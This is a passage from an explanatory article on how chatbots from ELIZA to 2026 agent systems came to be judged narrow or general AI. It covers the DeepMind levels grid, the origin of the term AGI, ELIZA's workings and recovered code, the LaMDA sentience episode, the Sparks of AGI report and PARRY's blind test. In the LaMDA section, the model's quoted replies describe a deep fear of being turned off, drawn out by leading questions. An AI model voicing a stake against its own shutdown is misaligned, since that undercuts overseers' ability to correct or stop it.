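# From ELIZA to language models: how chatbots came to be judged narrow or general

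## What "narrow" and "general" mean, and which systems were judged

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the first famous one, ELIZA, in 1966. It mostly turned people's own words into questions. Sixty years later, people can tell programs to write software and do tasks online. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that with its new model Astra "artificial general intelligence" might have arrived or be close.

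A narrow AI system works only on the task, or the few tasks, that its makers built it for, while a general system can take on a wide range of tasks. A person who mistakes a narrow program for a general one will give it work it cannot do, and a person who dismisses a general one as a toy will miss both its uses and its dangers.

Chatbots are unusually hard to judge as narrow or general. A chess program's limits are obvious because it accepts only chess moves, but a chatbot accepts any sentence and usually replies with one, whether or not it can deal with the subject. ELIZA would treat questions about tax law, grief and the boiling point of water in the same way.

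### Breadth, level and likeness to a person

Judgments of chatbots often conflate three properties that can vary independently. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, regardless of how well it does them. Performance level is how well it does a given task, usually compared with people. Humanlikeness is how much its behaviour resembles a person's.

A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster and more reliably than any human, and it does nothing else. Early language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, could attempt many tasks but often did them badly. A person could ask GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, for a story, a summary or a translation, but the result was often garbled. Musser draws the same contrast in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), describing calculators as "superhuman but narrow" and the first large language models as general "though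 barely articulate". ELIZA differed from both. Its replies could sound like a person's, but it had only one routine and no knowledge behind it.

*Position: Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), classifies systems by breadth and performance separately, in a grid with two columns, narrow and general, and six rows of rising performance. The voice assistants Siri and Alexa are in the narrow column on the "Competent" row, which requires at least the level of the median skilled adult. The chess machine Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are in the same column, two rows higher. ChatGPT is in the general column, but only on the "Emerging" row, where a system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. The calculator is on the bottom row, "No AI", despite its ability at arithmetic, so that row mixes how well a machine works with whether it counts as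 AI.

The same language models appear twice in this grid, as competent and narrow on short essays and simple coding, and as emerging and general on cognitive tasks at large. This is because Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard, so the range shrinks as the standard rises. Breadth and level differ, but nobody can measure breadth without first deciding how good an attempt must be to count. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that current language models were already general intelligences, because they could do so many kinds of thing. Morris and colleagues answered, of the same models, that a system which does mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet a general intelligence.

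Counting tasks is also difficult. A language model trains on a single task, predicting the next word, and in that sense it is as specialised as a chess engine. Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's article that this task is special because it requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and that the range of possible requests therefore becomes "open-ended". No one has settled how many tasks make a system general, either. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) pointed out that the DeepMind grid doesn't specify which tasks count or how many are needed.

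The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives a rougher criterion that avoids the count. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he describes a narrow system as one that people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure when the context or the specification changes a little. By this criterion, an assistant that sets timers perfectly is still narrow if its developers have to write a new function before it can plan a menu.

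If the criterion is applied strictly, nothing is general. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), conceded that every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in the Scientific American article and denies that general intelligence exists, "artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities, some of which work against each other. Her example is young children, who learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. It makes more sense to treat generality as a matter of degree, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), with a scale whose top step is the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

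Morris and colleagues deliberately left humanlikeness out of the DeepMind grid. They classify systems by what they can do, regardless of whether the systems think or understand as people do. They also note that the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human through a text conversation, often shows mainly how easy people are to fool. Everyday usage is less precise, and Agüera y Arcas complains in Musser's article that many people who say "AGI" now mean superhuman intelligence, or are really asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul.

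### Where the words came from

Researchers tried to build general programs before they called AI systems "narrow" or "general". In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Their account, published in Computers and Automation in 1959, treats solving a problem as turning one object into another with permitted operators. In chess the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves; in logic the objects are statements and the operators are rules of inference. GPS compares the current object with the goal, picks out an important difference, and searches for an operator that would reduce it. If that operator cannot yet be applied, GPS sets a smaller goal of making it applicable. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated this with a parent taking a son to nursery school. The parent needs to reduce the distance to the school, which a car can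 do. The car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

The General Problem Solver was called general because its search methods were separate from any subject matter. The same methods could work on logic, trigonometry or algebra once someone supplied the definitions and rules. This sense of "general" describes how the program was organised and gives little indication of how many tasks it could do. Newell (1963) wrote in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* that the name expressed an "aspiration" to handle a wide range of tasks as well as a fact about the design. The version in the guide had two complete subject areas, symbolic logic and a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. The common core took about 4,700 words of computer memory. Programmers had written roughly 2,100 more for logic and 900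 more for the puzzle, and each further subject would have needed its own addition.

John McCarthy, another founder of the field, spoke about generality in a 1971 prize lecture but did not produce a written version that satisfied him until fifteen years later. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), he wrote that AI programs' lack of generality had been obvious "even in 1958". The clearest symptom was that a small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting the whole program, starting with the data structures. In McCarthy's opinion, GPS failed as a general problem solver because most problems do not come in the form of expressions to transform by rules, though it was the first system to separate the machinery for handling goals from the subject matter. He judged the problem of generality to be "almost as unsolved as ever". Newell continued to work on it, and according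 to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell*, he turned increasingly to finding and overcoming the inflexibilities of those first programs.

People still confuse the distinction between narrow and general AI with the one between "weak" and "strong" AI, which the philosopher John Searle drew in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Weak AI uses the computer as a tool for studying the mind, while strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. Searle argued against the strong claim by imagining a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The man's written answers could be indistinguishable from a native speaker's, even though he would not understand any of the Chinese.

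Searle's argument directly addressed a Yale program that answered questions about simple stories, such as visits to restaurants, but he said it also applied to ELIZA. In his view, such programs, like adding machines, understood nothing. His argument does not depend on how many subjects a program covers, so a system could be completely general without being strong AI. The confusion between the two ideas comes from later writers. Goertzel recalls that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for machines with broad, human-level ability and "narrow AI" for the opposite.

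The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. In the next sentence, Gubrud adds that such systems need not copy the brain or be "conscious". This counts against Morris and colleagues' reading, which takes the comparison with the brain to make this partly a definition by inner workings. What mattered to Gubrud was that the systems could replace people in work from running a mine to planning a battle, so the definition is based on breadth and level of ability and explicitly leaves out humanlikeness.

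Hardly anyone adopted the phrase, and a few years later people who didn't know of Gubrud's paper coined it again. According to Goertzel, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001. The book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, presents itself as naming a previously unnamed body of work. It defined AGI partly by the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and to learn to solve problems that the systems "didn't know about at the time of their creation" (quoted in Burnell and colleagues).

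Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the new term caught on among researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks, with Deep Blue's chess as the main example, and who wanted to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard it as "a pejorative" that dismissed everyone else's research as frivolous, and noted that many of the supposedly narrow projects later helped the field advance. Yet Goertzel had rejected the older pair of terms partly because "weak" seemed needlessly insulting to the people who built such systems.

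Nobody who used ELIZA in 1966 had the labels "narrow AI" and "AGI", so the evidence for early verdicts lies in what people said the program could do or understand. Someone who said that ELIZA understood them was talking about a mind or a humanlike manner. Such a remark is often weak evidence that they also thought it could do other things.

### The systems

The table lists the main generations of conversational system by date of publication or release.

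| Date | System | How it works | What a person could ask of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | ELIZA | Finds keywords in a typed sentence and rearranges them into a reply | Talk in the style of a session with a psychotherapist |
| 1972 | PARRY, by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby | Matches patterns, and adjusts its replies by running values for fear, anger and mistrust | Interview questions, which it answers in the role of a paranoid patient |
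| From 1995 | ALICE and similar bots | Look up each input in a large hand-written stock of patterns and replies | Small talk and stock questions |
| 2011, 2014 | Siri, Alexa | Turn speech into text and match the request to a fixed list of functions | Timers, weather, music, messages, simple facts |
| 2019, 2020 | GPT-2, GPT-3 | Predict how a text continues, after training on a great deal of writing | Anything that fits into a text to continue, with erratic results |
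| 2022, 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | Predict text in the same way, with further training to follow instructions | Essays, code, explanations, exam questions, advice |
| 2026 | Agents that run on models such as OpenAI's Astra | Let a language model act over many steps with a browser, a computer and other tools | Whole pieces of work, such as building and testing software |

It is not seriously disputed that the systems up to Siri and Alexa were narrow. According to Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI*, every AI system in practical use until very recently was clearly narrow, and no serious researcher claimed otherwise. Anyone who credited ELIZA or the original Siri with broad ability was therefore wrong, which raises the question of what misled them. Experts disagree about whether language models are narrow or general, partly over facts and partly over which of the three properties should count.

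Even the settled cases can receive ratings that look contradictory. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that grades AI systems on scales of ability, gives Siri a low mark for language, level 2. It finds significant weaknesses in Siri's knowledge and reasoning, and rates its command of language, and of several languages, below ChatGPT's. Morris and colleagues label Siri "Competent", which sounds more favorable. But the OECD rates Siri's command of language as a whole, while Morris and colleagues use the DeepMind grid to rate how well Siri does the limited set of tasks it is meant to do.

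Evidence of how people judged these systems includes first-hand accounts from users and builders, and researchers' blind tests, in which judges did not know whether they were talking to a program. It also includes records of what people asked the systems for, news coverage of each new system, surveys, forecasts, and experiments on how people guess a system's breadth from a few answers. Test scores, including results on long and unfamiliar tasks, provide a check on those judgments, and the published arguments over whether AGI has arrived depend on what the scores mean.

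## What individual users and builders reported

Like a case report in medicine, a first-hand account of talking to a machine can show that something happened at least once, but not how often it happens, because unreported cases aren't counted. Much of the folklore about chatbots rests on a few such accounts. Weizenbaum told stories about the people who used ELIZA. In 2022 a Google engineer published his conversations with a language model called LaMDA, and in 2023 a team at Microsoft described months of informal tests on an early version of GPT-4.

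The mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that whether people see intelligence in something depends on their own "state of mind and training" no less than on the thing itself. He expected a person who had worked out a machine's rules to see no intelligence in it, while someone else might. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes this passage and connects it with two opposite errors. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than its workings justify because it replies in language. The "AI effect" is the habit of saying that a task requires intelligence, then denying it once a machine can do the task. Turing worried that experts would lean towards the second error, which is one reason he wanted ordinary people as judges.

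### How ELIZA produced a reply

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how his program worked in the hope that readers would stop being impressed by it. He wrote of this change of view, "Few programs ever needed it more." ELIZA followed a script, a separate file of keywords and rules, so the program itself contained no psychotherapy. Its famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist of Carl Rogers's school, encouraging patients to talk by reflecting their words back to them.

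The sentence "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", from the conversation that Weizenbaum published, shows nearly all of how ELIZA works. ELIZA reads from left to right and looks up each word in the script's list of keywords. "Well" isn't on the list, so ELIZA reaches the comma without having found a keyword and discards everything before it. If it had already found one, it would have discarded everything after the comma, so it only works on a single phrase. As it reads on, it changes the pronouns "my" and "me" to "your" and "you", which leaves "your boyfriend made you come here".

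Next, the program chooses a keyword. Keywords can have ranks, and the program picks the highest-ranking one. Here "my" is the only candidate. In another example, "I know everybody laughed at me", Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I" because he thought people who complain about everybody usually have a specific person in mind. ELIZA could then ask who in particular the user was thinking of.

Each keyword has a list of patterns, which Weizenbaum called decomposition rules. The first pattern under "my" requires a later word that the script tags as family, such as "mother" or "father". "Boyfriend" lacks this tag, so the pattern fails. The next pattern is (0 YOUR 0), in which each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. It matches and splits the sentence into an empty part, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here".

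A reassembly rule then builds the reply. The first available rule is (YOUR 3), which means "print 'your' and then the third part", so ELIZA types YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. The next time a sentence fits the same pattern, the program uses the next rule on the list, which begins "Why do you say your". It uses every rule on the list before repeating one.

If a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA usually gives a reply that would suit almost anything, such as "Please go on". But whenever "my" is the top keyword, the program also prepares an extra reply and stores it for later. At the end of the published conversation, the user types only "Bullies", which is not a keyword, and ELIZA uses a stored reply, asking whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program has not connected the boyfriend with the bullies, since any input without a keyword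 would have produced the same reply at that point in the conversation. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that any other continuity readers had noticed in the dialogue was "entirely illusionary", since each reply responded only to the sentence just before it.

### What ELIZA's users seem to have believed

The best-known evidence from 1966 is a single sentence in which Weizenbaum reported that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA, with its DOCTOR script, was not human. He didn't say how many subjects there were, how long they had talked or what he had told them beforehand. Taken at face value, the remark is about whether ELIZA seemed human. Subjects who believed that a person was typing would naturally have assumed that the person could also cook or do arithmetic, but that would have been a belief about people in general, and nobody recorded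 whether they had thought about it.

Weizenbaum told the story of his secretary the following year, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it. After typing a few sentences while he watched, she asked, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum took this as evidence of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding.

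Another possible reading is that she didn't want her boss to read what she was typing, just as people want privacy when they write in a diary, even though they don't think the diary understands them. Weizenbaum doesn't report asking her what she thought the program could do, so the story gives no direct evidence about how broad she thought its abilities were, and only ambiguous evidence about whether she thought it understood her.

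The setting also makes it hard to infer what users thought. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one side can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. The same reply from a travel agent would suggest ignorance. A user could therefore find ELIZA perceptive without ever seeing it answer a factual question, and could attribute its failure to answer one to psychiatric technique.

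According to Weizenbaum, first-time users of DOCTOR were also told to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, to pretend that the program was a psychiatrist, and never to step out of role. He found it "remarkable how quickly" the replies deteriorated when someone did. He thus knew the program's limits and steered people away from them. This was reasonable for a demonstration, but it makes users' good impressions weak evidence of what they would have concluded if they had been free to explore.

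In the same 1967 paper, Weizenbaum described a newer ELIZA that could do calculations. After a user gave it the formulas for some areas and the radius of a ball, it asked whether to treat the ball as a sphere and then calculated the area. But it had only about a dozen keywords that led to rules, and when it couldn't interpret a sentence it replied that it didn't understand. Weizenbaum remarked that DOCTOR could perhaps cope with a sentence about what "the call of the sea" means, while the newer program could not. Someone who tried both for five minutes might well have called DOCTOR the broader system because it never said it didn't understand. Weizenbaum had already proposed a better test in 1966, which was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told, instead of just keeping the conversation going. DOCTOR discarded nearly everything people typed, so it had almost nothing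 to draw conclusions from.

Weizenbaum's later accounts are darker. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*). The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a lecture summary of the book, lists three reactions that shocked him: people wanted private conversations with ELIZA, therapists suggested automated therapy, and people believed the program had solved natural language understanding.

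Only the last of these reports comes close to judging ELIZA general. A machine that really understood language could follow a conversation about any subject, so anyone who believed ELIZA did had greatly overestimated its range. This report is also the vaguest of the three, because it is Weizenbaum's summary, ten years later, of what other people thought. He had seen the danger of such overestimation by 1967, when he wrote that no one could yet build a program that understood natural language "in the most general sense".

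The proposal for automated therapy has a firmer source. Kenneth Colby, the psychiatrist who later built PARRY, published it with two colleagues in February 1966, a month after Weizenbaum's paper. *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) suggested that a computer system could handle "several hundred patients an hour", according to a passage quoted by EMHIC Global, and added that the system would not replace the human therapist, who would help to design and run it. Colby had advised Weizenbaum on the programming tools behind ELIZA at least three years earlier and was developing therapy programs of his own, but popular accounts, including EMHIC Global's, tend to present the proposal as a sign that ELIZA had fooled doctors.

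Colby's group made an optimistic claim about how well a machine might do one job, which isn't evidence that they thought the machine was general. Weizenbaum's objection, published in 1967, was also about performance. He said that psychotherapy was not his field and that unsolved technical problems would delay Colby's goal for a very long time.

### What the recovered program changes

Nobody had seen the original ELIZA code for about fifty years until it was found in 2021. Most people who said they had used ELIZA had used a version written by someone else. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, traces these versions to two main sources. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote one in the language Lisp soon after reading the 1966 paper, and it spread among researchers over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. Shrager himself wrote the other in BASIC.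 The magazine *Creative Computing* printed it in 1977, and hobbyists typed it into their first home computers. Recollections of "ELIZA" may therefore describe different programs, which is a good reason not to pool them.

Shrager and the archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original ELIZA program among Weizenbaum's papers at MIT. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe getting it running in December 2024 on a simulated IBM 7094, the type of computer Weizenbaum had used, after writing a few missing functions and correcting a one-character error. Using the script from the 1966 paper, the program reproduced the published conversation except in two places, where it differed because this version lacked one type of rule. So the machine's side of the famous dialogue is authentic, or very nearly so. But Weizenbaum chose to print this one dialogue, and the archive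 contained many others, some of which he had edited by hand.

The restored program can also crash when someone types a number, as in "You are 999 today", though no visitor seems to have reported this. The problem might never come up while a patient talked about her mother, but a user who wanted help with a household budget would have found it within a minute.

The code also corrects smaller details of the legend. IEEE Spectrum says the program created its illusion in "a mere 200 lines of code", but Software Heritage's *ELIZA* counts 411, and Lane and colleagues put the whole set of routines it needed at around 2,600. IEEE Spectrum also describes the secretary as "insisting" that Weizenbaum leave, but in his own account she asked politely. The recovered program includes a complete teaching mode, which let users type a plus sign and then add or change rules during a conversation. Weizenbaum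 barely mentioned this mode in print, although he chose the program's name because users could teach it, like Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller who learns to speak like a lady in Shaw's *Pygmalion*.

Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret a machine's replies, with DOCTOR merely as the example, and never meant to build a chatbot. The 1966 paper partly supports this. In it, Weizenbaum listed experiments he would like to see, including one in which people know they are talking to a machine and the researcher finds out what the conversation leads them to believe about it. An unpublished outline in the archive, which he signed, develops the idea. Shrager calls this reading a hypothesis, and Weizenbaum's later comments to the historian Pamela McCorduck suggest a different one, because they made ELIZA sound more like a caricature of a therapist.

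Whatever he intended, he never ran the experiments. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA, with a different script, to study two-person communication. They noted that its plausible conversation "often leads to dispute over the alleged intelligence of the computer", but they regarded such disputes as a distraction and didn't record who said what.

ELIZA was also more general than its reputation suggested. A script was data that anyone could replace, and by 1966 scripts existed in Welsh and German. Edwin Taylor, a physicist at MIT, wrote one to question students about how to synchronise clocks in New York and San Francisco. ELIZA was general in the same way as the General Problem Solver. People who talked to DOCTOR saw only that script and could not judge the others.

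### LaMDA and the question of sentience

LaMDA was a language model that Google had trained on dialogue and web text. *LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications* (2022), by Romal Thoppilan and colleagues at Google, explains that human raters judged whether its replies were sensible, specific and interesting, and that Google used their ratings to tune the model. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who tested such systems in Google's Responsible AI group, began talking to LaMDA in the autumn of 2021 to check whether it would produce hateful or discriminatory language. By 2022 he had come to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own.

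Lemoine published his main evidence in June 2022 as *Is LaMDA Sentient? — an Interview*. In it, LaMDA's replies discuss the themes of *Les Misérables*, interpret a Zen saying, tell a fable about a wise old owl and describe a deep fear of being turned off. Lemoine and a colleague had compiled the text from several sessions. They said they had edited some of their own prompts but none of the model's replies, and had sometimes reordered the exchanges. They also asked leading questions. Early on, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and the model agreed when he asked whether that was true.

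Lemoine should have been more cautious when LaMDA, asked what made it happy, mentioned spending time with friends and family, since it had no family. He interpreted such statements charitably, much as ELIZA's users did when they supplied a reason for an odd question. But a model that continues a conversation as a person might would be expected to make these statements whether or not it felt anything. Google had already shown LaMDA speaking as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane, and no one took those conversations as evidence that Pluto had feelings.

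Nitasha Tiku, who broke the story for the Washington Post in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022), came closest to providing an independent check. When she asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered that it thought of itself as an "AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said that Tiku had not treated it like a person, so it had given her the robot she wanted. He may well have been right, but if the model's account of itself changes with the questioner's expectations, his own transcript is weak evidence too.

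Google told the Post that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's claim and found no evidence for it and a good deal of evidence against it. The company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and in July it dismissed him and called his claims "wholly unfounded". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the Post that people had built machines that generate words mindlessly but hadn't learned "how to stop imagining a mind behind them".

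The dispute was about sentience, but both sides also began judging what the system could do. Lemoine told the Post that, if he hadn't known what LaMDA was, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight "that happens to know physics", a remark that combines humanlikeness, level and range of knowledge. In his interview with LaMDA, he asked why its use of language made it a person if ELIZA was not one. LaMDA replied that it understood language and did not merely look up responses by keyword. From an engineer, that would have been a fair point about the difference in ability between the two programs, but it has no bearing on whether LaMDA felt anything.

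Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, slid the opposite way, from denying sentience to denying intelligence. In *Nonsense on Stilts* (2022), he answered the claim of sentience by saying that neither LaMDA nor GPT-3 was "remotely intelligent" and that such systems only matched patterns. Rejecting sentience doesn't require a view on intelligence. Agüera y Arcas, the Google researcher, helped review Lemoine's claim and dismissed it. Days before the story broke, he had written in the Economist that conversations with LaMDA made him feel the ground shift under his feet. By 2023 he was arguing in print that such models were already generally intelligent, which is consistent with rejecting Lemoine's claim.

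### "Sparks" and the early GPT-4

Of the three cases, only the Microsoft report was meant to judge breadth. Sébastien Bubeck, Varun Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. They had been using an earlier, text-only version of the model while OpenAI was still developing it. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, who described it as a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly from experience.

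Bubeck and colleagues thought that standard tests would be a poor guide to GPT-4's abilities, because the huge, undisclosed body of text it was trained on might have included the questions. They preferred to invent tasks and follow up on the answers, an approach they compared to psychology. They asked GPT-4 to prove, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4's answer was to lay the eggs on the book in three rows of three and rest the laptop on top, while the previous ChatGPT model's answer included balancing eggs on the nail.

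Their most famous request was for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language that describes pictures with typed commands. The result was crude but recognisable. To test whether the model had memorised the code, they gave it a version with the horn removed and asked it to put the horn back. It did so in roughly the right place. They repeated the original request over a month, and the unicorns improved as OpenAI refined the system.

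The team also tested GPT-4 on 100 programming problems that had appeared online after the model's main training period. It solved about 38% at the first attempt, close to the rate for human users of the site where the problems appeared. In preliminary trials with multiple-choice questions, it got around 80% right on the American medical licensing exams and about 70% on a national bar exam. Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

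They also reported failures. GPT-4 correctly answered only 58% of single-digit problems such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 when it had no room for working, but it did much better when it wrote out the steps. It also failed to write a short poem whose last line reversed the words of the first and still made sense, which they took as a sign that it could not plan ahead. The other gaps they listed included a lack of long-term memory and an inability to keep learning from experience. Their own chosen definition mentions both planning and learning, so these are serious omissions for the word "incomplete" in their conclusion to cover.

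Critics objected first to the selection of examples. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times in May 2023 that big companies were turning the research paper format into "P.R. pitches". Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, so the suspicion was natural. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" says in its introduction that its approach is subjective and informal and may not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. The researchers argued that fixed tests could not capture what was new about GPT-4. This is a good argument for inventing tasks, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't have written a hundred in advance and reported how many GPT-4 got right. Without such a count, readers can't tell how many poor unicorn drawings GPT-4 produced before the excellent one they see.

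In *The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?* (2023), Marcus objected that outsiders could not examine the model or its training data, and so could not tell reasoning from recall. The unicorn horn test partly addresses this objection, as do the programming problems, whose dates make simple memorisation unlikely. The exam results are weaker evidence, since old exam questions are widely available online. The public also never had access to the version tested in the paper. Bubeck later said in a lecture at MIT that the unicorns had got worse once OpenAI began training the model for safety. Trying the same prompt on the released GPT-4 therefore could not refute the paper or fully confirm it.

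### Who asked, what failed and who could check

In all three cases, the person making the report had a large influence on the questions. Weizenbaum confined his visitors to the role of patient. Lemoine asked a model about its inner life after telling it what he hoped to hear. Bubeck's team asked by far the widest range of questions and tried to surprise the system. This makes their report much better evidence about breadth, because even a long conversation about feelings tests very little else.

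The Microsoft team also kept the best record of failures, though they rarely said how many attempts they had made. Weizenbaum said in general terms that ELIZA replied poorly outside its script, and he deserves more credit for this than he gets in the popular story. Lemoine's interview left out tangents that its editors considered irrelevant to sentience, but those tangents might have shown the model losing track of the conversation.

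The order is almost reversed for how easily others can repeat the probe. Weizenbaum printed the DOCTOR script and explained the rules in enough detail for Cosell to build a working copy from the article, and anyone with a laptop can now run something very close to the original. *Sparks* tested a model that is not public, though its prompts are. Outsiders could not talk freely to the version of LaMDA that Lemoine used, except for a journalist, who got a different answer.

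How much weight such a report can bear also depends on the claim it is meant to support. One well-documented success refutes the claim that a machine could never write a rhyming proof, and *Sparks* contains several such successes. But calling a system general is also a claim about all the tasks that nobody tried. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know how the author chose the tasks and how many attempts failed, and the accounts of the secretary's request for privacy and the unicorn drawing don't include that information.

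## Blind conversation tests, 1972 to 2026

Researchers who run blind tests count every verdict, including those against the machine, so they record failures that are missing from the accounts by Weizenbaum, Lemoine and Bubeck's team. The tests also address a narrower question, because judges decide only who is human and don't assess how many kinds of thing their partner can do.

### Turing's proposal

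Alan Turing described his "imitation game" in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each witness tries to pass for the human. The machine succeeds if judges cannot reliably pick out the person.

Turing had earlier accepted chess as a first test of machine intelligence. According to Gonçalves, he turned to conversation because two critics, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, had dismissed chess in 1949 as bound by rules and demanded mastery of human language. Conversation also has no fixed subject. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, quotes Turing's remark that questions and answers can introduce "almost any of the fields of human endeavor". Turing imagined judges asking about mathematics, chess and poetry, and a program built for one of these would soon fail at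 the others.

The test can measure a machine's breadth only if the judge raises a range of subjects. The rules don't require this, so a judge may spend five minutes on the weather and learn only whether the machine can discuss that subject.

### PARRY and the psychiatrists

PARRY, Kenneth Colby's simulation of a paranoid patient, was perhaps the first program to face a controlled experiment of this kind. It checked each of the interviewer's sentences for hostility and kept values for anger, fear and mistrust. "You belong in a hospital" counted as an attempt to dominate and raised anger, while a threat of electric shocks raised fear. Mistrust rose whenever either of them did. The program then took a ready-made reply from a list that suited those values. When it recognised nothing in a sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the topic or started a new one.

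In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (1972), Colby and Hilf had eight psychiatrists each interview a paranoid patient and the program PARRY by teletype, a kind of remote typewriter. They did not tell the interviewers about the program, to avoid "the asking of irrelevant questions". They then sent pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists who knew that one of the two was a program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) picked correctly. In case psychiatrists were simply bad at recognising computers, Colby and Hilf sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right.

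Accounts of the result often say, wrongly, that 33 psychiatrists were right 48% of the time. The 48% was the computer scientists' score, and neither group had 33 members. The psychiatrists did about as badly, but with only 41 replies, Colby and Hilf could conclude only that the true rate among all psychiatrists was probably between about 36% and two thirds.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about breadth, because the "irrelevant" questions were the ones that would have exposed a narrow program. The judges could not ask any questions themselves. In the transcript that Colby and Hilf printed, PARRY complains that people stare, mentions a trip to the Bay Meadows racetrack and alleges crooked gambling there, while the psychiatrist keeps to the subject of what is upsetting the patient. Colby and Hilf acknowledged these limits. They wrote that the ideal judges would know both psychiatry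 and computing and would conduct the interviews themselves, and that their program "would not pass such a stringent test". They had built it to try out a theory of paranoia, so it only had to behave like a patient in a psychiatric interview.

Weizenbaum answered with a parody, which Shieber reprints. He announced a model of infantile autism that responded to every input with silence, and noted that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached. Almost any machine can pass as a person if the experimenter picks someone from whom judges expect strange answers or none.

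### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, funded an annual contest, named after him, that began at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. He reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test. The organising committee, which included Weizenbaum, knew that no program of the time could pass one, so it limited each terminal to a single topic and required judges to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile".

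Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee, describes the committee's attempts to define this. One suggestion was to allow anything a person might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. That would permit "Are there any zoos in Washington?" but not a question about whether Washington was bigger than a breadbasket.

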